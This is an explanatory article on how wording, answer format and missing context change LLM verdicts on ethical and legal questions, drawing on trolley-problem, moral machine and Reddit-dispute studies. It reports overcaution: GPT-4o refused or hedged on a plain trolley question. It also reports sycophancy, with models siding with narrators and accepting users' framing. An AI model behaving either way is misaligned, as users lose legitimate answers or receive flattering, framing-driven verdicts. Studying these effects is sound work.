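# How large language models handle ethical and legal questions under fixed prompts and missing context

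## What a fixed prompt is, and what it can leave out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People ask chat products built on LLMs, like ChatGPT and Claude, moral and legal questions such as whether they owe a friend an apology or whether a landlord may keep the deposit. Lawyers use these products too, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, tested an OpenAI model because legal professionals use ChatGPT more than any rival.

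Researchers have found two recurrent faults in models' answers to ethical and legal questions. A model's verdict can change when only the wording of the question or the procedure for getting an answer changes. A model can also give a firm verdict when the question omits the fact, recent event or change in the law that decides it. Both faults involve the prompt, which is the text the model receives.

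A small invented case will serve throughout. A user types: "My neighbour's camera films my back garden. Is that wrong, and is it legal?"

### From question to verdict

A researcher who wants to put this case to twenty models starts with a prompt template, a set text with slots. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives the example "Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}". Inserting a tweet turns the template into a prompt. For the moral half of the garden question the template might be:

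> Read the case below. Is what the neighbour does morally wrong? Answer yes or no. Case: {CASE}

A fixed prompt is a single template used unchanged throughout a study or product. A prompt variant is a rewording or reformatting meant to keep the question the same. The template above is a forced choice because it allows only the listed options. It also sets where the instructions go, whether the verdict comes before the explanation, and whether the options have labels such as A and B. These choices make up the elicitation protocol.

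In a product, the developer puts a text called the system prompt before the user's words. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation. Under Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model should answer legal questions with facts for the user's own decision rather than confident recommendations, and should note that it is not a lawyer. It may decline a yes-or-no format on a contested issue, and it should try to address an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. A researcher who uses the same model through the API, the interface for programmers, does not get these instructions automatically, and so is not testing what app users encounter.

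The software around a model assembles the prompt, processes the answer and calls outside tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness may also fetch documents, such as a statute on surveillance cameras, and place them in the prompt so that the model answers from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Without RAG, the model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone.

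The model then produces its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a set of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random these draws are. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Because of the random draws, two runs of an identical prompt can end in different verdicts, and *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) lists hardware and system design as further causes. A model's noise floor is how often its verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated exactly. The flip rate, the share of cases in which a change to the prompt changes the verdict, means little without the noise floor for comparison. If rewording flips 8% of a model's verdicts and repetition flips 7%, the rewording has had very little effect.

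The last part is the rule that turns the model's text into a verdict. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), from before the chat era, describes templates with an answer slot whose text the researcher later maps to a label. "Yes" is easier to map than "It depends on whether the camera records sound." The researcher can discard an answer like the second one, count it as a refusal, ask again, or have another model classify it. A language model that scores or labels another model's answers is called an LLM judge.

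Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, illustrate the whole process with 22 models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put each dilemma in three question forms, with the two possible actions in both orders, and repeated every combination ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 60 answers per dilemma. They used rules to match answers to actions and an LLM classifier to handle refusals and invalid replies. How a study handles such replies matters a good deal, because if it codes every conditional answer as invalid, it excludes from its results the behaviour one would want from a careful adviser.

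### Why researchers and products fix the wording

Researchers fix the prompt mainly so that they can compare models. If one model got a blunt question and another a polite one, nobody could tell whether the models or the questions caused a difference in verdicts. A fixed prompt also lets others repeat the study or run it on later models. Product developers need consistent output because other code has to process it. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), a study of templates in real applications, looks among other things at the many ways developers ask for the same output format.

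A fixed prompt also saves money. A provider can process an unchanging opening once, store the result and reuse it, which is called caching. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Anthropic puts the slot for the current date a few lines from the end of the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. This makes sense for caching because everything above the date stays the same. Using many wordings costs more. Sauter and Schirmer had 302 base scenarios and 585 variations of them. At 60 answers each, that is about 53,000 answers per model, compared with 887 for a single wording sampled once.

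When a study uses only one wording, nobody can tell whether a verdict depends on the case or on the phrasing. Phrasing does change moral verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), changing only the narrative perspective flipped more than a fifth of them. The choice of prompt can also change how models rank against each other. In *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation of models on programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower at detecting security flaws with one prompt than with another. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that rankings can also change with the sampling settings, so a comparison should state those settings as well as the prompt.

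Averages hide much of this. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that accuracy stays modestly stable when questions are paraphrased, while the answers to individual questions fluctuate. Stable accuracy may be enough for someone ranking models, but the person with the garden asks only once and could get a different answer by wording the question differently.

A fixed prompt can leave out the same information every time it is used. If the template has no slot for the country and the cases do not mention one, repeating the test will not show what the model does when it knows the country. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise moral evaluations for relying on prepackaged scenarios with the relevant features already highlighted, and for doing too little to test whether a model recognises that it needs more information.

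### Invariance and responsiveness

Invariance requires a model to give the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Responsiveness requires it to change the verdict when a relevant fact changes, and to withhold the verdict or make it conditional when that fact is missing.

Both ideas are older than chat models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed them from software testing and applied them to programs that label text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another should not change the label, but Google's commercial product failed 20.8% of these tests. Adding a plainly negative phrase should not make the label more positive, and the same product failed 34.6% of those tests. The method is attractive for ethics because the researcher only compares two outputs and doesn't need an answer key.

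For the garden, the edits sort roughly as follows.

| Edit to the case | Is it wrong? | Is it legal? |
|---|---|---|
| "Films my back garden" becomes "films the garden behind my house" | Same answer | Same answer |
| "Yes or no" becomes "no or yes" | Same answer | Same answer |
| The user adds that the fence is green | Same answer | Same answer |
| The user names the country | Usually the same | May change |
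| The user gives the date of the filming | Usually the same | May change |
| The camera also records conversations | May change | May change |
| The neighbour wants to watch the user's children, not to deter burglars | Should change | May change |

The same edit can matter to the ethical question and not the legal one, or the reverse, so a researcher has to sort edits separately for each. Even a paraphrase can add a fact. Replacing "films" with "records" implies that the camera stores footage rather than only showing a live view, and it may also suggest that the camera captures sound. A model that changes its verdict in response to such an addition hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

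A model can meet either requirement and fail the other. One that answered every version of the case with a remark about mutual respect would be perfectly invariant but useless. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that generic, template-like answers would get full marks on their own invariance test. The opposite failure is a model that changes its verdict in response to the burglar, the children and even the green fence.

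In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to edited cases in Chinese criminal law. A model should keep its answer if the edit is legally irrelevant, and give the new correct answer if the edit changes a material fact. GPT-5.2 on its own scored 0.74 for changing its answer when the law required a change, and 0.06 for keeping it when nothing material had changed.

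That contrast overstates the difference. The irrelevant edits behind the second figure were attacks, such as misleading legal references and instructions to reach a given verdict, so the figure doesn't show how the model would respond to an honest paraphrase. The first score, as the paper defines it, counts any change of answer, right or wrong, so a model that changed its answer at every edit would score 1. The separate score for naming the correct statutes was 0.69. Chen and colleagues also built a system that checks the model's proposals with a logic solver. It raised the first two scores to 0.84 and 0.26, which still leaves the model easy to mislead.

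The evidence for invariance is better on moral cases, though it concerns only the features models identify, not their verdicts. Kilov and colleagues asked eight 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added emotional anecdotes, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. A program scored how similar the lists were in meaning. Mean similarity was 0.80 to 0.86 between lists for the clean and noisy versions of a case, against 0.57 to 0.69 between lists for unrelated cases. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that similar distractors could shift moral judgments by over 30%. The two findings are compatible, because a model may still name privacy and security as the relevant considerations in the garden case but weigh them differently after reading a sad story.

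In ethics, deciding which edits to a prompt are irrelevant is itself a moral judgment. Sauter and Schirmer varied their dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family. Most of the resulting shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. The researchers treat all these variations as morally relevant, and their 132 human respondents also shifted their answers. But vivid description doesn't change the underlying consequences, so someone who thinks only consequences count would call the shift it causes a failure of invariance.

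### Three kinds of missing context

The garden question is underspecified, meaning that it omits facts on which the right answer depends. The user knows where the house is, and may know whether the camera picks up sound and what the neighbour wants it for, but has not said. More training cannot supply these facts, and a web search is unlikely to find them. The model can abstain, which means withholding a definite answer by refusing, asking for a fact, or answering conditionally ("if it records your conversations, then ..."). Refusing is the least useful of these, and a model that still abstains after the user has supplied all the relevant facts is also unresponsive.

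A developer can write a fixed prompt that tells the model to check for a missing fact, provided somebody foresaw the question. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 tells the model to ask for a child's age and weight when a user asks about children's medicine and gives neither. It has no similar instruction for questions about cameras, and no prompt could include one for every dispute between neighbours.

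The missing item may instead be a recent event. Suppose the camera's maker admitted last week that strangers can watch its customers' footage. This affects whether the neighbour should leave the camera running, but the user may not have heard about it. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff is the end of August 2025 for GPT-5.4 and the end of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. Information about later events has to come from a search or the prompt. For example, the Opus 5 prompt includes a notice about US export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, and adds that the notice is the model's only source of information about these events. Outdated training data can also make a model confidently wrong. Willison recounts that a Claude model trained on data that included Trump's false claim to have won the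 2020 election would deny that he was president, so Anthropic had to correct this in the system prompt until a newer model's cutoff made the correction unnecessary.

When a law changes, the newest version may not be the one that applies. Suppose a stricter camera law took effect in July and, as is usual, the law in force at the time of the filming (the fact date) governs the case. A model whose training ended in May would wrongly apply the old law to filming in August, an error called post-cutoff staleness. A model that has the new law, from training or from a retrieved document, might wrongly apply it to filming in March. This error is called recency bias, the preference for a newer version of a law when an older one governs. A search engine corrects post-cutoff staleness but may well encourage recency bias. In either case the model needs the fact date, which only the user can give. If the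 prompt omits it, the model can miss that a change in the law affects the case.

### What counts as a right answer

Once the place, the date and the facts are settled, the legal half of the question often has an authority that a grader can check, such as a statute, a regulation or a judgment. Until then, there is no such authority, and a benchmark that marks "legal" as correct for the bare garden question would be rewarding a guess. Even when a court has decided the case, a model whose answer differs from the decision has not necessarily made an error. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* lists ambiguity and lack of context among the possible causes of a mismatch, and ranks sound reasoning from the facts above predicting the outcome. Some legal questions depend on ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers would understand the words of a legal text. Whether a doorbell camera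 counts as "surveillance equipment" may be one of these questions, and part of the evidence for answering it is how people use the words.

Moral questions usually have no authoritative answer to look up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the difficulties that a recent roadmap by Haas and colleagues sets out. Evaluators cannot easily tell whether a model is reasoning morally or reproducing patterns in its training data. Many considerations interact, including some that are not moral, and a model can answer from incompatible moral standpoints on different occasions. Researchers therefore compare models with ordinary people, check answers against experts' weighted lists of what a good answer should mention, or test for consistency.

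None of these methods is fully reliable. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses in online surveys may be compromised, increasingly because respondents let an AI answer, so a "human" baseline may partly reflect a model's answers. Expert rubrics are expensive. LLM judges are cheap and agree with human preferences over 80% of the time on general tasks, but using one to grade moral sensitivity assumes that LLMs already have the ability being tested. Consistency can be checked without a grader, but a model can be consistently wrong. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) nevertheless proposes measuring moral competence by structural conditions similar to consistency rather than against a human baseline.

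So no grader can mark "yes, it is wrong" as simply correct in the garden example. A grader can still check that the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, that it changes if the camera is there because of the children rather than burglars, and that it does not assume a purpose the user never mentioned.

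## How question wording and answer format change moral verdicts

Much of the evidence on wording comes from two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, would approve of both acts, but many people would pull the lever and refuse to push.

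For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, researchers asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five, two weeks after its release in 2022. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers started a new conversation each time, so the reversals may have come from the wording, from random sampling or from both.

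### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) used one fixed wording and made 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, 41.5% of responses were yes to pulling the lever and none were yes to pushing. For the reasoning model o1-mini, the figures were 99.2% and 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues saw "clear evidence" that models' ethical stances had shifted as their logical abilities grew.

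Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he tested two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, alongside GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. All four date from 2024 or early 2025, and their verdicts are no guide to those of current models, so the replication is more useful as evidence about the method.

The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and allowed only a yes or no and the number of deaths in reply. Himmelreich wrote three variants. The reversed version asks for "No or Yes", the described version replaces the opening sentence with a full account of the scenario, and the neutral version asks "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" He collected 100 answers from each model for each wording. The table gives the percentage of yes answers on the trolley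 problem.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Reversed | 14 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Described | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Neutral | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

When asked the original "Should I" question about sacrificing one person to save five, GPT-4o said no only 17% of the time. It refused to answer 21% of the time, and 48% of the time it discussed the dilemma without giving a clear answer. Himmelreich concludes that "Should I" triggered safety refusals, presumably because it reads as a request for advice about killing someone, and that the resulting low yes rate looked like a moral stance against the sacrifice. When he asked whether the sacrifice was permissible instead, the refusals disappeared, and so did the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models.

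His explanation is probably incomplete. In the variant that described the scenario, he changed only the opening, so the model still had to answer "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time. Asking for advice alone therefore can't cause the refusals. They appeared when he asked for advice about a scenario that the prompt named but did not describe.

Himmelreich also offers GPT-4o mini as a counterexample, because it isn't a reasoning model but said yes to the original prompt every time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, GPT-4o mini still said yes to the trolley problem when he swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The GPT-4o result is stronger evidence against the original claim, because the low and high figures both come from the same model.

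Part of the original finding held up for the footbridge dilemma. GPT-4o never answered "yes" to pushing under any wording. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini answered "yes" 71% of the time and o3 43%. With the original prompt, the figures were 2% and 5%, but o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55%, so that prompt hid most of the difference between these models and GPT-4o. Reasoning models seem more likely than GPT-4o to endorse pushing, although under some wordings they answer "no" more often than "yes".

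GPT-4o mini almost never advised pushing but called it morally permissible 92% of the time. These answers can be consistent, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do, though Himmelreich treats the two questions as equivalent. But the model answers yes so readily that its answers probably don't reflect this distinction.

Himmelreich also found, unexpectedly, that GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30.3% on 5 March to 14% on 14 March. The prompt, settings and model version number were the same, and the rates were steady within each session. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which are separate from the model, but he had not recorded the code that OpenAI's API returns to identify the configuration behind each answer. This problem does not affect his comparison between wordings, because he collected all of that data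 on one day, but it could affect a study that tests one model in spring and another in autumn.

### Labels, order and an unbalanced dataset

Reversing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" changed the yes rates of the models Himmelreich tested by at most 12 percentage points. But on the footbridge dilemma, it turned many of the reasoning models' refusals into a no. For o3, refusals fell from 55% to 28% of answers, while no answers rose from 40% to 66%. Other researchers found that the labels of the options matter as well as their order. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) had models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A program generated tens of thousands of scenarios, each with a "Case 1" and a "Case 2" that differed in features such as the number, age or species of the victims. Takemoto used the models' choices to estimate how much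 weight each model gave to each feature, and found that models broadly shared people's preference for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced earlier results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and then changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always either chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all of its estimated preferences reversed. The reversal was odd because a model that always picks (B) should show no preferences if the features are evenly spread across the two options.

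The groups were not evenly distributed between the labels Case 1 and Case 2. In the scenarios that compared a larger group with a smaller one, Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have appeared to favor saving more lives. In all 24,831 scenarios with passengers against pedestrians, the same group appeared under the same label. Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios and ran several models on it. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% of them. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B were much less influenced by the labels and showed consistent preferences, though these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

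On the balanced set, four open models also changed verdicts when only "Case 1" was replaced with "(A)". The flip rate was 53% for Llama 2 7B, 38% for Mistral 7B, 36% for Llama 3 8B and 20% for Llama 3.1 70B. A model guessing at random would have a flip rate of 50%. Across all 16 versions of the prompt, which included trivial edits like a different separator between instruction and scenario, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in 12.6% of scenarios and Llama 2 7B in none.

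Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings do not hold, which seems right for the smaller models. Their flip rates somewhat overstate the effect of wording, because they include flips that would occur even if the same prompt were repeated, which the researchers did not measure separately. The models are also old. Their further claim, that such models lack the capacity for moral reasoning in dilemmas, goes beyond the data. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans over pets, which suggests that labels and order determine the answer mainly when the model has no strong preference.

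### A proposal and its negation

When a rewording changes a model's verdict, the cause may be a slight difference in meaning. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tried to rule this out by using sentences whose logical relation is known in advance. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and must agree or disagree.

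Nobody can coherently agree with both sentences. Rejecting both is less clearly a mistake, because the sentences are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. Someone who thinks the neighbour is free to keep or remove the camera will reject both "he should remove it" and "he should not remove it". If an act is not optional in this way, a coherent model that rejects one sentence has to accept the other. Robbing a store is hardly optional, so rejecting both sentences about it is also a sign of error.

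Elkins and Chun tested 16 models, most of them from late 2025, on 14 dilemmas, with 30 answers to each prompt. They converted every answer into a verdict on the act, so disagreeing with "He should not rob the store" counted as favouring robbery. These are the shares of answers that favoured the act.

| Models | "should" | "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
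| Four models of Chinese origin | 37% | 21% |

The small models disagreed with most sentences of either kind, which looks like a failure to process "not". The averages also conceal large swings in single cases. For the robbery, the figure for the US models rose from 40% to 98%. Sampling noise doesn't explain the results, since every model varied more across framings than simulated noise would produce, and setting the temperature to zero did not help. (The audit's most dramatic number, 100% endorsement by the small models, comes from longer sentences that changed more than the negation.)

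But the table overstates how far the models' moral views moved. Two trained annotators read 198 of the responses, including the explanations. Of the 102 that the conversion had counted as favouring the act, the annotators judged that 39 did not favour it, and in 25 of those the explanation opposed it. For example, a model might disagree with "He should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. By the annotators' codes, support for the acts across all models fell slightly, from 34% under "should" to 26% under "should not", whereas the conversion had shown a rise for most models. The annotators found only one response that called an act permissible but not required, so the gap in the logic explains almost none of the inconsistency.

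Much of the instability is therefore in the agree-or-disagree field rather than in the opinion the model then expresses. The format made models fill in that field before explaining their answers, which may have contributed. The instability matters less than it appears from the table to a person who reads the whole answer, but just as much to software that reads only the field. Elkins and Chun also tried GPT-4o mini as a judge in place of the annotators. It matched their final codes on 81% of responses but never used the categories for uncertain answers and refusals, so it would have recorded every abstention as a verdict.

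### Four parts of a yes-or-no answer

Suppose a model answers no to both "Do you approve of the neighbour's camera?" and "Do you oppose it?" It may be biased towards the word "no", towards whichever option comes last, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Researchers cannot distinguish these biases with an ordinary yes-or-no question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates them from one another and from the model's stance, its actual view of the act. The study used 20 established dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including several from 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna.

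Each dilemma has one course that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Let p₊ be the share of answers that choose this course when choosing it means saying yes, as with "Do you approve?", and p₋ the share when it means saying no, as with "Do you oppose?". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

If a model chooses a course of action 30% of the time when that requires answering "yes" and 80% of the time when it requires answering "no", its stance is +0.1, which is nearly neutral, and its pull is −0.5, which is strongly towards "no". If the model were asked only whether it approves of the action, it would appear to oppose it, because it would answer "yes" only 30% of the time.

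Huang measured the pull once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. Half the difference between the results is the effect of position, and half their sum is the effect of the word. The word effect still combines a preference for the word "yes" or "no" with a preference for affirming or rejecting. He therefore ran another test using the neutral labels A and B for the answers, and varied which letter meant affirming, which option came first and whether the question was about approval or opposition. This isolates what he calls verdict attachment, a preference for affirming (or rejecting) whatever the question proposes, regardless of form. All the pulls are on a scale from −1 to +1.

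| Model, reasoning off | Pull with "yes" first | Position | Word | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

The position figure for Luna follows from the other two by subtraction. With "yes" printed first, Sonnet 4.5 chose the rule-breaking course 91 percentage points less often when that meant saying yes than when it meant saying no. It favored the word "no" and the last option, but showed no measurable bias against affirming. Some planned answers from the two Claude models were unusable, so the exact values for those models are less certain than the direction.

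Luna chose a course of action 42 points more often when choosing it meant affirming the question's proposal. The usual check, which asks the question both ways round and compares the answers, would miss this because a preference for affirming can cancel an opposite aversion to the word "yes". The result held when Huang replaced A and B with other labels. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern more weakly, at +0.26 and +0.32 in two configurations. Newer models were not generally less biased, and all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias.

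To check the stance itself, Huang had the models rate each course and its alternative on numerical scales instead of answering yes or no. The resulting stances spread over the whole range from −1 to +1, and equivalent versions of the rating question typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21. The pulls were largest on dilemmas where this stance was close to neutral and faded where it was firm, which is consistent with what Oh and Demberg saw with lives and pets. A test made up of easy cases will therefore make almost any model look unbiased.

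Reasoning helped unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most intensive reasoning setting nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect, and in Luna it cut verdict attachment from 0.42 to 0.22. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of requests.

Dropping the answer options was the most effective remedy. Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had a separate model record which course of action they had chosen. The models chose one in about 97.5% of their answers, and judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. The recorded choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with the numerical ratings. The test used only twenty familiar dilemmas, many of which the models have probably seen in training. Still, the result is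 evidence against the idea that models have no stable moral views to measure, at least on these cases.

### Do people do the same?

People's judgments depend on wording too. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that describing the same outcomes differently changes people's choices, and survey researchers have studied the effects of question order and phrasing for decades. One could object that a model trained on human text is only doing what people do.

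Some of the evidence for this likeness compares different acts rather than different descriptions of the same act. *A moral Turing test* reports that two early GPT-3.5 models reproduced a "moral framing effect" found in people, who are more willing to sacrifice someone in impersonal cases like the trolley problem than in personal ones like the footbridge. But pushing a man is a different act from pulling a lever, so models that change their verdict between these cases may be responding to a morally relevant difference rather than to the wording.

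Comparisons that use one fixed wording also can't show whether people or models are more easily swayed by wording. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the questions that people had answered in earlier studies. This is a fair test of whether the verdicts match, but testing which group is more easily swayed requires changing the wording for both. The researchers name option order and labels as possible biases in the models' answers.

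Models were less consistent than people in studies that compared the two. According to Huang, a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models contradicted themselves between approving and opposing far more than people did. Oh and Demberg cite survey experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues in which models changed their answers after typos and scrambled letters, which people are known to tolerate. The negation audit did not compare models with people, so it doesn't show how many people would also have trouble with "He should not rob the store".

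Human inconsistency only partly excuses the same inconsistency in models. A person who agrees that a man should rob a store and also that he should not has made a mistake, even if it is a common one. Survey researchers know that question order affects people, so they vary the order and balance the options. The same precaution makes sense for models, and Takemoto's dataset shows what can happen without it.

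### Attempts to remove the sensitivity

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to make three small open models from 2023 and 2024 less sensitive to framing. Their benchmark retells moral, medical, legal and family decisions to stress a particular value, a short or long time horizon, or vivid detail. This framing flipped 28.6% of decisions for Llama 3.1 8B, 21.9% for Mistral 7B and 32.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. Plain paraphrases, the baseline, flipped roughly 11% to 23%, depending on the model and which part of the text was reworded, so framing accounts for only part of these flips.

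Two obvious remedies increased flip rates. When Hwang and colleagues instructed the models to evaluate objectively, the rates rose above 50% for all three. Asking for a rationale before the decision also raised them.

The VALIGN method involves no retraining. It first adds a system prompt that tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide it. It then alters the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that encodes the text at a given stage of the model's computation. It adds a direction taken from the model's own description of its values and subtracts the four directions along which time and vividness framings had shifted the hidden state most.

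Flip rates fell to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen, a large improvement for Llama and a small one for Mistral. The method needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial API do not have. Flip rates also don't show whether the steered models would still react to a fact that matters, and some of the reframings may have changed such facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably judge the two differently.

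De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, retrained a small version of Google's Gemma 4. For each of 156 dilemmas drawn from classic literature, the model wrote eight competing arguments under each of five ethical theories. It then compared its own arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred. It judged every pair in both orders, and if its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The training was meant to improve moral judgment by improving the arguments, but it also made verdicts more consistent. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the options flipped 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% after.

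Nothing suggests that the verdicts improved. On everyday advice questions, the model sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before). It accepted the user's framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%) and picked the right moral of a fable slightly less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%). Hedged or indirect advice fell from 25.5% of its answers to 6.2%, but this is not an improvement if the question leaves out a fact the answer depends on.

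Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced order flips further, to 2.1%. They also reduced how often the model sided with the narrator, to 26.8%, but it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

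## How the telling of the story and the judging procedure change moral verdicts

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually tell the story from their own side. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva of the University of California, Berkeley, examines how much the verdict depends on how the story is told and, when the story is unchanged, on the procedure for judging it.

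The stories come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and commenters decide who was in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, four models from late 2024 and early 2025. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say it needed more information, and then explain its choice in a paragraph.

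### Retelling the same dispute

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did none of the judging, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits that deleted an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Two changed the point of view. The other six added or replaced a sentence to make the narrator look better or worse. The baseline was each model's majority verdict over three runs on the original post, and the noise floor is the share of posts on which those three runs disagreed. The table gives percentages.

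| Change to the post | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 3.9 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Surface edit | 7.3 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Persuasive cue | 12.1 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 17.2 | 22.8 | 27.0 | 30.2 | 24.3 |

Surface edits probably have a small real effect on verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as harmless because their average flip rate, 7.5%, lies within the range of the models' noise floors. But GPT-4.1 flipped almost twice as often after a surface edit as its noise floor would suggest. The noise floor is also a high bar, because three runs have more chances to disagree with one another than one new run has to depart from the majority. Some of the edits were less trivial than intended. One deleted the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three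 of the four models changed their verdicts. At least three also changed their verdicts when an edit moved a conversation about an inheritance to breakfast, which is harder to justify.

Point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above any model's noise floor. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Rewriting posts in the third person, with the narrator as "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The first-person version flipped 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person. That edit mainly removed Reddit slang, changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?"

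The judging prompt changed along with the story. For the original posts, it named the forum and used the forum's labels, such as NTA for "not the asshole". For the rewritten posts, it left out the forum and used labels such as "Not_At_Fault". The 24.3% is therefore not the effect of narrative perspective alone. Most of the effect appeared without any change of speaker, and new labels can flip verdicts by themselves, as Oh and Demberg found with self-driving cars. Isolating perspective would require comparing the third-person version with the rewritten first-person one, using the same labels for both.

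Flips were most likely on posts where a model already gave different verdicts when asked twice. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped most often (the paper gives two rates for them, 30.2% and 54.0%), while verdicts against the other party flipped least often. Only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's. The rest moved between verdicts such as "the other party is at fault" and "no one is at fault", both of which clear the narrator.

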